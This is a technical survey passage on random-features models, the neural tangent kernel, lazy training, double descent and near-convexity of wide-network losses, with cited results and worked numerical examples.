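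The $\sqrt n$ has a rough explanation. A ridge penalty suppresses the directions in which the kernel's eigenvalue is well below $\lambda$. The eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a bounded sum, so at most on the order of $1/\lambda = \sqrt n$ of them can exceed $\lambda$, and the features need to reproduce only those directions. On easier problems, the error of kernel ridge regression falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and matching that rate may take more features unless the distribution of the random weights suits the problem.

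This result fixes the problem and lets the number of examples grow. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, let the input dimension $d$ grow too, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Let $R(n,m)$ be the test error with $n$ examples and $m$ features. If $n$ and $m$ are far apart, and neither is close to a whole power of $d$, then

$$R(n,m) \approx \max\{R(n,\infty),\, R(\infty,m)\}.$$

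The smaller of $m$ and $n$ therefore determines the error. Once $m$ is well above $n$, the model performs as well as its infinite-width kernel, and adding more features doesn't change the error.

### Exact errors from four numbers

Rudi and Rosasco prove only an upper bound on the excess error. In high dimension, convexity makes it possible to calculate the errors themselves. *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2020) does this for inputs with $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The label depends on the input only through one projection $\xi^\top x$, for example through its sign, and may be noisy. The loss is convex, with a ridge penalty. The analysis lets $n$, $m$ and $d$ go to infinity in fixed proportions, such as three examples and two features per input dimension. In this limit, the training and test errors no longer vary from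 one random draw to the next, and both can be calculated by solving an optimisation problem over four scalars.

Their derivation begins by replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones. With $z$ a standard Gaussian number, let $c_0 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]$, $c_1 = \mathbb{E}[z\sigma(z)]$ and $c_*^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2] - c_0^2 - c_1^2$. The feature $\sigma(w_j^\top x)$ becomes

$$c_0 + c_1\,w_j^\top x + c_*\,z_j,$$

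where $z_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. In the limit, the surrogate features have the same means and covariances as the real ones. For the ReLU, $c_0 \approx 0.40$, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_* \approx 0.30$. The nonlinear part of $\sigma$ thus acts like noise, and in this regime the model learns only the linear part of its target.

Next, Dhifallah and Lu remove the large random matrix $B$ from the training problem. A convex function is the maximum of its tangents, so they can rewrite training as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ and a maximum over a vector $u$ with one entry per example. $B$ then appears only in the term $u^\top B\theta$. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem lets them replace this term with $\|u\|\,g^\top\theta + \|\theta\|\,h^\top u$, where $g$ and $h$ are random vectors, without changing the limiting value of the problem. The theorem requires the rest of the objective to be convex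 in $\theta$ and concave in $u$. Each entry of $h$ enters the loss of one training example, and in the limit the effects of $g$ and $h$ average out to fixed values, which leaves a problem over four scalars.

The loss enters this small problem only through its Moreau envelope,

$$M_\ell(a; s) = \min_z\Big\{\ell(z) + \frac{(z-a)^2}{2s}\Big\},$$

averaged over random values of $a$. One can think of $a$ as the model's output on an example it has not trained on, and of $z$ as its output after training on that example. Moving from $a$ to $z$ lowers the loss but has a quadratic cost, and a larger $s$ makes the move cheaper. For the squared loss on a residual, $\ell(z) = \frac12 z^2$, the minimum is at $z = a/(1+s)$. If $s = 4$, a typical error of 1 on new data corresponds to an error of 0.2 on the training data. For other losses $z$ is a nonlinear function of $a$, but finding it is still a one-dimensional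 convex problem.

The solution yields the test error. Suppose that the label is the sign of $\xi^\top x$, flipped with probability $p$, that $\xi$ has length 1, and that $\sigma$ is odd, meaning $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$. The trained model's score on a new input then behaves like $c_1 q\,\xi^\top x$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $r$, where $q$ and $r$ are two of the four scalars. The probability of a mistake is

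$$p + \frac{1-2p}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{c_1 q}{\sqrt{c_1^2q^2 + r^2}}\right).$$

With no label flips and equal amounts of signal and noise ($c_1 q = r$), the model is wrong on a quarter of new inputs.

### When the Gaussian replacement is valid

Dhifallah and Lu had to assume that replacing the features with Gaussian ones leaves the errors unchanged, although simulations supported this. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it under certain conditions. They swap the real feature vectors for Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and bound how much each swap changes the minimum loss. This works because the penalty is strongly convex, so no single example can move the minimiser far. The proof also requires a smooth convex loss and a smooth, odd $\sigma$, which excludes the ReLU. Even so, in their simulations with the ReLU,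 the errors with real and Gaussian features were already very close at $d = 200$ and $n = 600$.

Later work relaxed these conditions and covered more kinds of training. Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, treat the squared loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights exactly to zero and is not strongly convex. They again arrive at four scalars, now with the Moreau envelope of the penalty. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) covers models that learn from the target's gradients as well as its values. Its error formulas come from a system of equations that has exactly one admissible solution because the training problem is strictly convex. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) treats regression on artificially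 modified copies of the data. Some of the error bounds in its proof grow like $1/\lambda^4$ as the ridge penalty $\lambda$ shrinks, so they are weakest for nearly unpenalised models.

The Gaussian replacement does not depend on convexity. Saeed and Montanari (2026; first version 2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that it holds for the training error with many non-convex losses. Their main condition is that some minimiser spreads its weight over many features. They show how the replacement can fail without this condition. Suppose that every input entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and that the loss is zero only when the output is $+1$ or $-1$. A model that puts all its weight on one entry has zero loss, but with Gaussian inputs and enough examples the minimum loss stays above zero.

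Saeed and Montanari need additional assumptions for the test error. A convex loss with a strongly convex penalty is one sufficient combination, provided that the Gaussian model's errors converge. The min-max theorem that reduces the Gaussian model to a few scalars also requires convexity.

### Which minimiser does training find?

As in any over-parameterised linear model without a penalty, many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and the algorithm and its starting point decide which one training finds. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the exact answer for the squared loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\Phi$ be the feature matrix, with one row per example, and $\Phi^+$ its pseudoinverse. If the model can fit the data exactly, training ends at

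$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + \Phi^+(y - \Phi\theta_0),$$

the minimiser closest to the starting point. From $\theta_0 = 0$ this is the smallest perfect fit, which is also the limit of the ridge solution as $\lambda \to 0$. Giving some parameters larger steps than others changes the measure of distance and hence the solution, although the loss function is the same.

### A peak where features equal examples

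As features are added, the test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

Two simulations by Dhifallah and Lu, each with $d = 400$ and averaged over 50 runs, show how the peak in test error depends on the loss. The regression task had 800 examples of a linear target with a little noise, ReLU features, the squared loss and $\lambda = 0.001$. Its test error peaked at $m/n = 1$, or 800 features. The classification task had 1,200 examples labelled by the sign of a projection, sign features, the logistic loss and $\lambda = 0.0001$. Its test error peaked at $m/n \approx 0.4$, or about 480 features. Both peaks came where the training error reached zero. The regression has to match 800 numbers, which generally takes 800 weights, whereas the classifier only has to get 1,200 signs right. The theoretical curves from the four-scalar problem agreed closely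 with the simulations.

For the squared loss, the peak occurs because the feature matrix is nearly square. To fit the data, the model divides each component of the targets by a singular value of this matrix, so very small singular values lead to very large weights. For example, an 800 × 800 matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers typically has a smallest singular value of around $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. With 3,200 columns it is about 28, some 800 times larger. At the peak, the loss is still convex and the minimiser is still a global minimum of the training loss, but its weights are huge, and their contributions largely cancel on the training data but not on new inputs.

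Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the whole test-error curve for ridge regression. It has the peak even when there is no label noise and the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs. The peak becomes infinitely high as $\lambda \to 0$. Their proof covers only positive $\lambda$, and they conjecture that the smallest perfect fit has the same test error as the limit $\lambda \to 0$ of their formula.

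Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*, trace the peak to the random draw of the inner weights. They train $K$ models on the same data, each with its own inner weights, and average their predictions. Let $v_1$ be the mean square of one model's prediction and $v_2$ the mean product of two models' predictions. The squared error of the average is then

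$$E_K = E_\infty + \frac{v_1 - v_2}{K}.$$

In their formulas for ridge regression with a tiny penalty, $v_1$ spikes at $m = n$ while $E_\infty$ stays smooth. A single model therefore overfits to its own random features, and averaging many models removes the peak. Mei and Montanari count this error as bias because their variance term includes only the effect of label noise, so the two accounts are compatible.

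A larger ridge penalty also helps, because it limits the effect of dividing by small singular values. Dhifallah and Lu used the squared loss on 800 examples with sign labels. Of the penalties they tried, $\lambda = 1$ gave the lowest test error, and with that penalty the error fell steadily as they added features. Mei and Montanari also found that the error falls steadily when the best $\lambda$ is used for each number of features. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because the loss is almost flat in the directions with small singular values, so training moves along them last.

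In Mei and Montanari's calculations, test error is lowest when there are far more features than examples. If the noise is weak enough, the best penalty in that regime is vanishingly small. In the Gaussian surrogate, when $m$ is much larger than $n$, the noise terms $c_* z_j$ add approximately $c_*^2$ to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix on the training data, as a ridge penalty would. For the ReLU this built-in penalty is about 0.09, and it remains when $\lambda$ goes to zero, which explains how a model can do well with almost no explicit penalty.

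## How does a very wide network come to behave like a linear model?

A random-features model has a convex training loss because its inner weights never change. An ordinary network trains those weights too, so its output is not affine in the parameters. But any smooth model is approximately affine in its parameters close to their starting values. Some very wide networks can fit their training data without leaving the region where this approximation is good, and when they do, they train almost like linear models.

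### The linearised model

The first-order Taylor expansion of a network's output around its starting parameters $\theta_0$ is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta; x) = f(\theta_0; x) + \nabla f(\theta_0; x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This linearised model is affine in $\theta$. Its offset is the network's initial output, and its features are the derivatives of that output with respect to each parameter. Any loss that is convex in the output of $f_{\text{lin}}$ is therefore convex in $\theta$, although $f_{\text{lin}}$ can be as nonlinear in $x$ as the network itself.

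In a two-layer network $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$ with fixed output weights $v_j$, the features for neuron $j$ are $v_j\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\,x/\sqrt m$. For the ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 or 0, so each neuron contributes a scaled copy of the input if it was active at the start, and zeros otherwise. Because the starting weights are random, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the linearised network as a random-features method whose features are gradients.

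### How the outputs move

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe training through the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Under gradient flow, the parameters obey

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\,\nabla f(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $i$. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

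$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = \nabla f(\theta; x)^\top\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x, x_i)\,\ell'_i, \qquad K_t(x, x') = \nabla f(\theta_t; x)^\top\nabla f(\theta_t; x').$$

The function $K_t$, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The outputs change by minus this kernel times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs.

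The equation is exact for differentiable models of any width. Neural networks are hard to analyse because $K_t$ depends on the current parameters and so changes during training. If $K_t$ stayed constant, the outputs would follow a simple descent on the loss, which is convex as a function of the outputs. Jacot and colleagues prove that this descent reaches a global minimum if the kernel is positive definite, meaning that its matrix on the training inputs has only positive eigenvalues.

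With the squared loss and a constant kernel, the equation has an explicit solution. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ kernel matrix on the training inputs, and let $f_t$ and $y$ be the vectors of outputs and targets. Then

$$f_t - y = e^{-Kt/n}(f_0 - y).$$

The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. With $n = 100$ examples, a component with eigenvalue 10 falls to 0.7% of its starting size by time 50, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 is still at 95%. Jacot and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow components are the most likely to contain noise.

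On a new input, the same equation gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt/n}\big)(y - f_0),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the values of the kernel between $x$ and the training inputs. As $t$ grows, this approaches kernel ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, fitted to the gap between the targets and the network's initial outputs. Given $K$ and the initial outputs, one can calculate the trained model without training it.

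### The constant kernel

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks of fixed depth whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide. First, the kernel at the start of training, which depends on the random weights, converges to a fixed function determined only by the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. Second, the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed training time, provided the nonlinearity has a bounded second derivative and the total size of the error signal stays bounded.

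Lee and colleagues showed how quickly networks of finite width $m$ approach the limit. They assumed the squared loss, a step size below a threshold, and a limiting kernel with positive eigenvalues on the training data. With high probability, the outputs of the network and its linearised model then differ by at most order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training. They let the widths of all the hidden layers go to infinity together, whereas Jacot and colleagues had to do this one layer at a time.

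Experiments from 2019 by the same group were consistent with this. The group trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. The linearised network, trained separately in the same way, had nearly the same loss and accuracy curves. The gap between the two networks shrank with width but grew with the size of the dataset, so a width that is large enough for a few hundred examples may be too small for many thousands.

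### Why the second derivatives shrink

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why the kernel hardly changes. They show that a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if its output is affine in the parameters, so how much the kernel changes depends on the size of the output's second derivatives. If no eigenvalue of $\nabla^2 f$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value within distance $R$ of $\theta_0$, then within that distance the output differs from the linearised one by at most $\epsilon R^2/2$, and the kernel changes by an amount of order $\epsilon R$.

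Take the two-layer network above with a single input number $x$, output weights $v_j = \pm1$ and a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh. Each trained weight $w_j$ affects only its own neuron, so $\nabla^2 f$ is a diagonal matrix with entries

$$\frac{v_j\,\sigma''(w_j x)\,x^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is its largest entry, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient's entries are also of order $1/\sqrt m$, but there are $m$ of them, so its length is of order 1. Small changes to many parameters can therefore add up to change a wide network's output, while the curvature along any direction stays small.

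For example, suppose $m = 10{,}000$, the output has to rise by 1, and $x$, $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ are all about 1 in size. Each weight can move by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output. The first-order effect is then $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$, as required. The second-order effect is at most $10{,}000 \times \frac12 \times 0.01 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$, so the linear approximation is off by no more than half a percent.

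Although each weight moves only 0.01, the whole weight vector moves a distance of 1. Liu and colleagues point out that this total distance does not shrink with width, because changing the output by a given amount requires the parameters to move at least that amount divided by the largest gradient length. The linear approximation therefore has to hold in a ball of fixed radius. For wide networks it does, because $\nabla^2 f$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, in a ball of any fixed radius around a random start, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Liu and colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a smooth nonlinearity and a linear output layer.

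The ReLU has a kink, so it needs a different argument. Sutherland's lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) bound the linearisation error of a two-layer network for both smooth nonlinearities and the ReLU. With a smooth nonlinearity, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ when the weights move a fixed distance, so cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes 100 times the width. For the ReLU, the bound falls only like $m^{-1/6}$, so the same cut takes a million times the width. The actual error can be smaller than either bound.

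The activations inside a network still change during training when its kernel is nearly constant. Jacot and colleagues already noted that each hidden activation changes less as the width grows, but that the changes matter collectively. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured these changes in wide ReLU networks and found that the total change in the last hidden layer does not vanish. They conclude that a strict division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple. But their finding is compatible with a constant kernel. If 10,000 activations each change by 0.01, the change has length 1, while a vector of 10,000 activations of size around 1 has length around 100. The relative change is about 1%, and it keeps falling with width.

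The loss is still generally not convex in the weights when the kernel is nearly constant, even near the loss's minima, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*.

### Scale as the cause

Scaling up a model's output can also make it train like its linearisation, even if the model is tiny. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed this for almost any smooth model in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, and named the linearised behaviour lazy training.

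Their criterion compares two effects of one small gradient step of size $\eta$. The loss falls by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/\mathcal{L}$. The model's gradient changes by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\,\|\nabla^2 f\|/\|\nabla f\|$. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second, because the loss can then fall a long way before the features change. For the squared loss, this leads to the condition

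$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0) - y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1.$$

Here $f(\theta_0) - y$ is the vector of initial errors, and the other norms give the largest second and first derivatives in any direction. Chizat and colleagues call $\kappa$ the inverse relative scale of the model. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training.

Scaling the model by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies its second derivatives by $\alpha$ and its squared gradient by $\alpha^2$, so their ratio falls by a factor of $\alpha$. If the initial output is zero, the initial error doesn't change, and $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$. Intuitively, a model with a large scale can reach the target with only a small movement of its parameters, and a smooth function is nearly linear over a small movement.

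Chizat and colleagues made this precise for gradient flow over a fixed training time. They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$ to compensate for the faster training of a scaled-up model. If the initial output is zero, the parameters move a distance of order $1/\alpha$. The model and its linearisation differ by only order $1/\alpha^2$ in their parameters and by order $1/\alpha$ in their outputs. These results do not require the loss to be convex.

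A model with one parameter shows all three rates. Let $h(w) = w^2 - 1$, start at $w = 1$, where $h = 0$, and train $\alpha h$ to output the target 1. The exact solution satisfies $\alpha(w^2 - 1) = 1$, so

$$w = \sqrt{1 + \frac1\alpha} = 1 + \frac{1}{2\alpha} - \frac{1}{8\alpha^2} + \dots$$

The slope of $h$ at the start is 2, so the linearised model is $2\alpha(w-1)$, and its solution is $w = 1 + \frac{1}{2\alpha}$. This differs from the exact solution by about $1/(8\alpha^2)$. At this $w$, the true model outputs $1 + \frac{1}{4\alpha}$, so the output error shrinks only like $1/\alpha$. The tangent kernel is the squared slope $4\alpha^2w^2$, which grows by a fraction $1/\alpha$ between the start and the exact solution.

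| $\alpha$ | Exact solution | Linearised solution | True output at the linearised solution | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41421 | 1.50000 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.04881 | 1.05000 | 1.025 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.00499 | 1.00500 | 1.0025 | 1% |

At $\alpha = 100$ this one-parameter model trains almost exactly like a linear one. Its loss still has a peak at $w = 0$, between the minima on either side, but $w$ never gets close to 0 during training.

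Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues pair neurons with equal inner weights and opposite output weights, so that their contributions cancel and the initial output is zero. In their experiments on synthetic data with 100 input dimensions, a network with only 50 neurons behaved like its linearised model once the starting weights were large enough.

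### How width produces scale

For two-layer networks, the effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Write the output as $a(m)\sum_j \phi(\theta_j)$, where $\phi(\theta_j)$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ and averages to zero over the random start. Chizat and colleagues prove that the expected value of $\kappa$ is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{m\,a(m)}.$$

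With the factor $a(m) = 1/\sqrt m$, both terms are $1/\sqrt m$, so the network becomes lazy as it gets wider. With $a(m) = 1/m$, the second term is 1 at every width.

In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, a factor of $1/m$ makes each neuron's derivative 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so every weight has to move by about 1 to raise the output by 1. The second-order effect can then be as large as $10{,}000 \times \frac12 \times 0.0001 \times 1^2 = 0.5$, half the size of the first-order effect. The linear approximation therefore fails, even though the network is just as wide. The $1/m$ factor is the scaling used in the mean-field limit, where neurons still move by a non-vanishing amount as the width grows.

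The mean-field scaling has a counterpart for deeper networks, the maximal-update parametrisation of Greg Yang and Edward Hu. It sets the sizes of the starting weights and training steps so that the hidden layers keep learning features as the width goes to infinity. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer. An infinitely wide network can therefore either train lazily or learn features, depending on the scaling.

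Liu and colleagues dispute that scale explains the original NTK results. Multiplying a model by a large $\alpha$ is equivalent to shrinking its targets to $y/\alpha$, and it makes $\kappa$ small only if the initial output is zero. The networks that Jacot and colleagues studied have initial outputs and targets of ordinary size. Their $\kappa$ is small because the ratio $\|\nabla^2 f\|/\|\nabla f\|^2$ shrinks with width, even though the initial error does not shrink. Liu and colleagues also show that changing the variance of the starting weights, with a compensating factor inside each layer, does not change this conclusion.

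This objection is correct about the mechanism, but width alone is still not sufficient. With a factor of $1/m$, the second derivatives vanish even faster than with $1/\sqrt m$, but the squared gradient shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant. With $1/\sqrt m$, the ratio falls as the network widens. The relative scale of Chizat and colleagues therefore covers both ways to get lazy training: a large multiplier on a model of any size, or many neurons combined with a factor that is not too small.

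### Which architectures stay lazy?

Liu and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function to the final output can stop a wide network from being lazy, even with the right scaling. If $\tilde f = \varphi(f)$, the tangent kernel of $\tilde f$ on a single input is $\varphi'(f)^2$ times that of $f$. Training has to change $f$, so it also changes $\varphi'(f)$, however wide the network is. For example, if $\varphi$ is the sigmoid and training moves a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, $\varphi'$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the kernel on that input shrinks by a factor of almost eight.

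In a 2020 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks of up to a million neurons on 60 data points in three classes. They computed one kernel for the raw scores and another for the softmax probabilities from the same weights. As the width grew, the change in the kernel for the scores tended to zero, but the kernel for the probabilities still changed substantially. A classifier is therefore lazy only if the softmax counts as part of the loss and not of the model. Even then, its scores keep growing under cross-entropy, which makes the linear approximation less accurate late in training. Liu and colleagues also prove that when the kernel changes, gradient descent still converges to a global minimum of the squared loss if $\varphi'$ stays away from zero and the network is wide enough.

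One narrow layer between wide ones also breaks the approximation. Many neurons in the next layer then depend on the same few numbers, so their second derivatives add up. Liu and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers. The first and third had 10,000 neurons, and the middle one had between 3 and 1,000. The kernel changed considerably when the middle layer was narrow, and the change shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that layer's width.

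Depth matters as well, because the theorems fix the number of layers $L$ while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow in fully connected ReLU networks. At the start of training, they found,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K_0(x,x)]^2} \approx e^{5L/m},$$

up to constant factors. This ratio would be 1 if the kernel were the same for every random start. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons the exponential is 1.05, but for a network as deep as it is wide it is about 148. The kernel then varies enormously from one random start to another.

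The kernel of such a network also moves as soon as training begins. With input dimension $d$, the first step of stochastic gradient descent on a single example changes $K(x,x)$ on average by a fraction of order

$$\frac{L^2}{m\,d}\,e^{5L/m}$$

per unit of step size. At fixed depth this falls like $1/m$, in line with the NTK theorems. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not vanish. Hanin and Nica add that such networks are numerically unstable to train unless $L/m$ is small. They conjecture that there is a range of small but non-zero $L/m$ in which training is stable and the kernel still adapts to the data.

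### What happens when the steps are too large?

Real training takes finite steps, unlike gradient flow, so the step size matters. For a linear model with the squared loss, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K/n$ at the start of training. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a step size below $2/(\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting $K/n$. The largest stable step size also depends on how the network is written. In the standard form, which uses smaller starting weights instead of $1/\sqrt m$ factors, the kernel grows in proportion to $m$, so the largest stable step size shrinks like $1/m$.

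Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that networks can survive steps somewhat above this limit by ceasing to be lazy. They first analysed a model simple enough to solve. It has two weight vectors $u$ and $v$ of length $m$ and outputs $f = u^\top v/\sqrt m$ on a single example with target 0. Its tangent kernel is a single number, $\lambda = (\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)/m$. One step of gradient descent changes the output and the kernel to exactly

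$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1 - \eta\lambda_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(\eta\lambda_t - 4).$$

At infinite width the terms with $1/m$ disappear, so the kernel stays at its initial value $\lambda_0$ and each training step multiplies the output by $1 - \eta\lambda_0$. If $\eta < 2/\lambda_0$, the output converges to its target and the model is lazy. If $\eta$ is larger, the output grows without limit.

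At finite width, if $\eta$ lies between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, the output grows until $f^2$ is comparable to $m$, which takes about $\log m$ steps. The neglected terms then become important, and by the second equation the kernel decreases by an amount that does not vanish with width. Once $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, the output shrinks and the loss converges to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult mechanism.

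For example, with $m = 1{,}000$, $\lambda_0 = 2$, an initial output of 1 and $\eta = 1.5$, iterating the two equations gives an output that changes sign and roughly doubles in size at each of the first three steps. Its size reaches about 19 at the fifth step, where the loss has risen from 0.5 to about 185. By the sixth step the kernel has fallen from 2 to 0.56, well below $2/\eta \approx 1.33$. The output then decays to zero, and the kernel settles at about 0.12. A linearised model with the same step size would have diverged.

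Above $4/\lambda_0$ the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three phases in their 2020 experiments with deeper networks and the squared loss, with a higher upper limit of around $12/\lambda_0$ for ReLU networks. Through the catapult, a network can leave the lazy regime at any finite width. The infinite-width theorems keep the number of steps fixed as $m$ grows, but a catapult needs a number of steps that grows like $\log m$. In practical networks, it happens within the first hundred steps or so.

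## Is the loss of a very wide network convex?

The loss of almost all networks is non-convex at any finite width. The loss of the linearised model is exactly convex, because that model is affine in its parameters. The loss of the network itself is nearly convex around the starting weights, where it can curve downwards only slightly, and less so as the width grows. Even in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of weights that fit the data perfectly, the network's loss is usually not exactly convex.

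### Two parts of the curvature

Averaging the Hessian of the composed loss over $n$ examples gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L} = G + S, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''_i\,\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^\top, \qquad S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\,\nabla^2 f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the output on example $i$. $G$ is the Hessian that an affine model with features $\nabla f_i$ would have, so it never has a negative eigenvalue. $S$ multiplies the network's own second derivatives by $\ell'_i$, which for the squared loss is the output error $f_i - y_i$. Second derivatives can have either sign, so all negative curvature comes from $S$.

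In a wide network with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the second derivatives of each $f_i$ are of order $1/\sqrt m$ within any fixed distance of the start. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of $\ell'_i$ times the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of any $\nabla^2 f_i$. Then no eigenvalue of $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$ lies below $-\epsilon$. Such a function is weakly convex, meaning that adding the small quadratic term $\frac\epsilon2\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex.

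Weak convexity preserves the earlier guarantees up to an error. If $\epsilon$ bounds the negative curvature throughout a ball of radius $R$, the graph of the loss rises above a chord inside the ball by at most $\epsilon R^2/2$. The tangent inequality becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top(\phi-\theta) - \frac\epsilon2\|\phi-\theta\|^2.$$

At a stationary point $\theta$ in the ball, the gradient term vanishes, so no other point in the ball has a loss more than $2\epsilon R^2$ lower. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, this bound is 0.02. However, the ball may not contain a point that fits the data well.

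### Ten thousand small negative curvatures

The two-weight model $abx$ has a wide version,

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i b_i,$$

a two-layer linear network evaluated on the single input 1. Train it with the squared loss on the target 1. Suppose that every weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$ and that half of the products $a_ib_i$ are $+1$ and half $-1$. The initial output is then 0 and the error is $-1$.

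The gradient of $f$ has entries $b_i/\sqrt m$ and $a_i/\sqrt m$, so its squared length, the tangent kernel, is 2. The matrix $G = \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ therefore has one eigenvalue of 2, and the rest are 0. The only non-zero second derivatives of $f$ are with respect to $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the same $i$, and they equal $1/\sqrt m$. Since the error is $-1$, for each $i$ the matrix $S$ has the eigenvalue $-1/\sqrt m$ in the direction that raises $a_i$ and $b_i$ together, and $+1/\sqrt m$ in the direction that raises one and lowers the other.

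With $m = 10{,}000$ there are 20,000 weights, and $S$ has 10,000 eigenvalues of $-0.01$ and 10,000 of $+0.01$. $G$ acts only along $\nabla f$, so it has no effect on vectors perpendicular to $\nabla f$. In the eigenspace of $S$ for $-0.01$, these vectors form a space of dimension 9,999, and the same is true for $+0.01$. The full Hessian therefore has 9,999 eigenvalues equal to exactly $-0.01$ and another 9,999 equal to $+0.01$. The last two are the eigenvalues of a $2\times2$ matrix with trace 2 and determinant $-1/m$.

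| Eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | Number |
|---|---|
| 2.00005 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9,999 |
| −0.00005 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 9,999 |

The negative eigenvalues add up to about $-100$. With a million neurons, each would be only $-0.001$, but their sum would be about $-1{,}000$. Widening the network weakens the downward curvature in each direction but adds more such directions. Near-convexity depends only on the most negative eigenvalue, because the curvature along any straight line is at least that eigenvalue, however many directions the line combines.

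Gradient flow has an exact solution here. The weights in pairs with a positive product grow by a factor $e^\tau$ and the others shrink by the same factor, so the output is $\sqrt m\sinh(2\tau)$. It reaches the target when $\tau \approx 0.005$. By then every weight has changed by half a percent, the weight vector has moved a distance of 0.71, and the kernel has risen from 2 to 2.0001. The weights stay in the plane of the two exceptional eigenvectors, so they never move along the 9,999 directions with curvature $-0.01$. If noise pushed them slightly along one of these directions, that displacement would grow by only half a percent during training, because the negative curvature shrinks to zero with the error.

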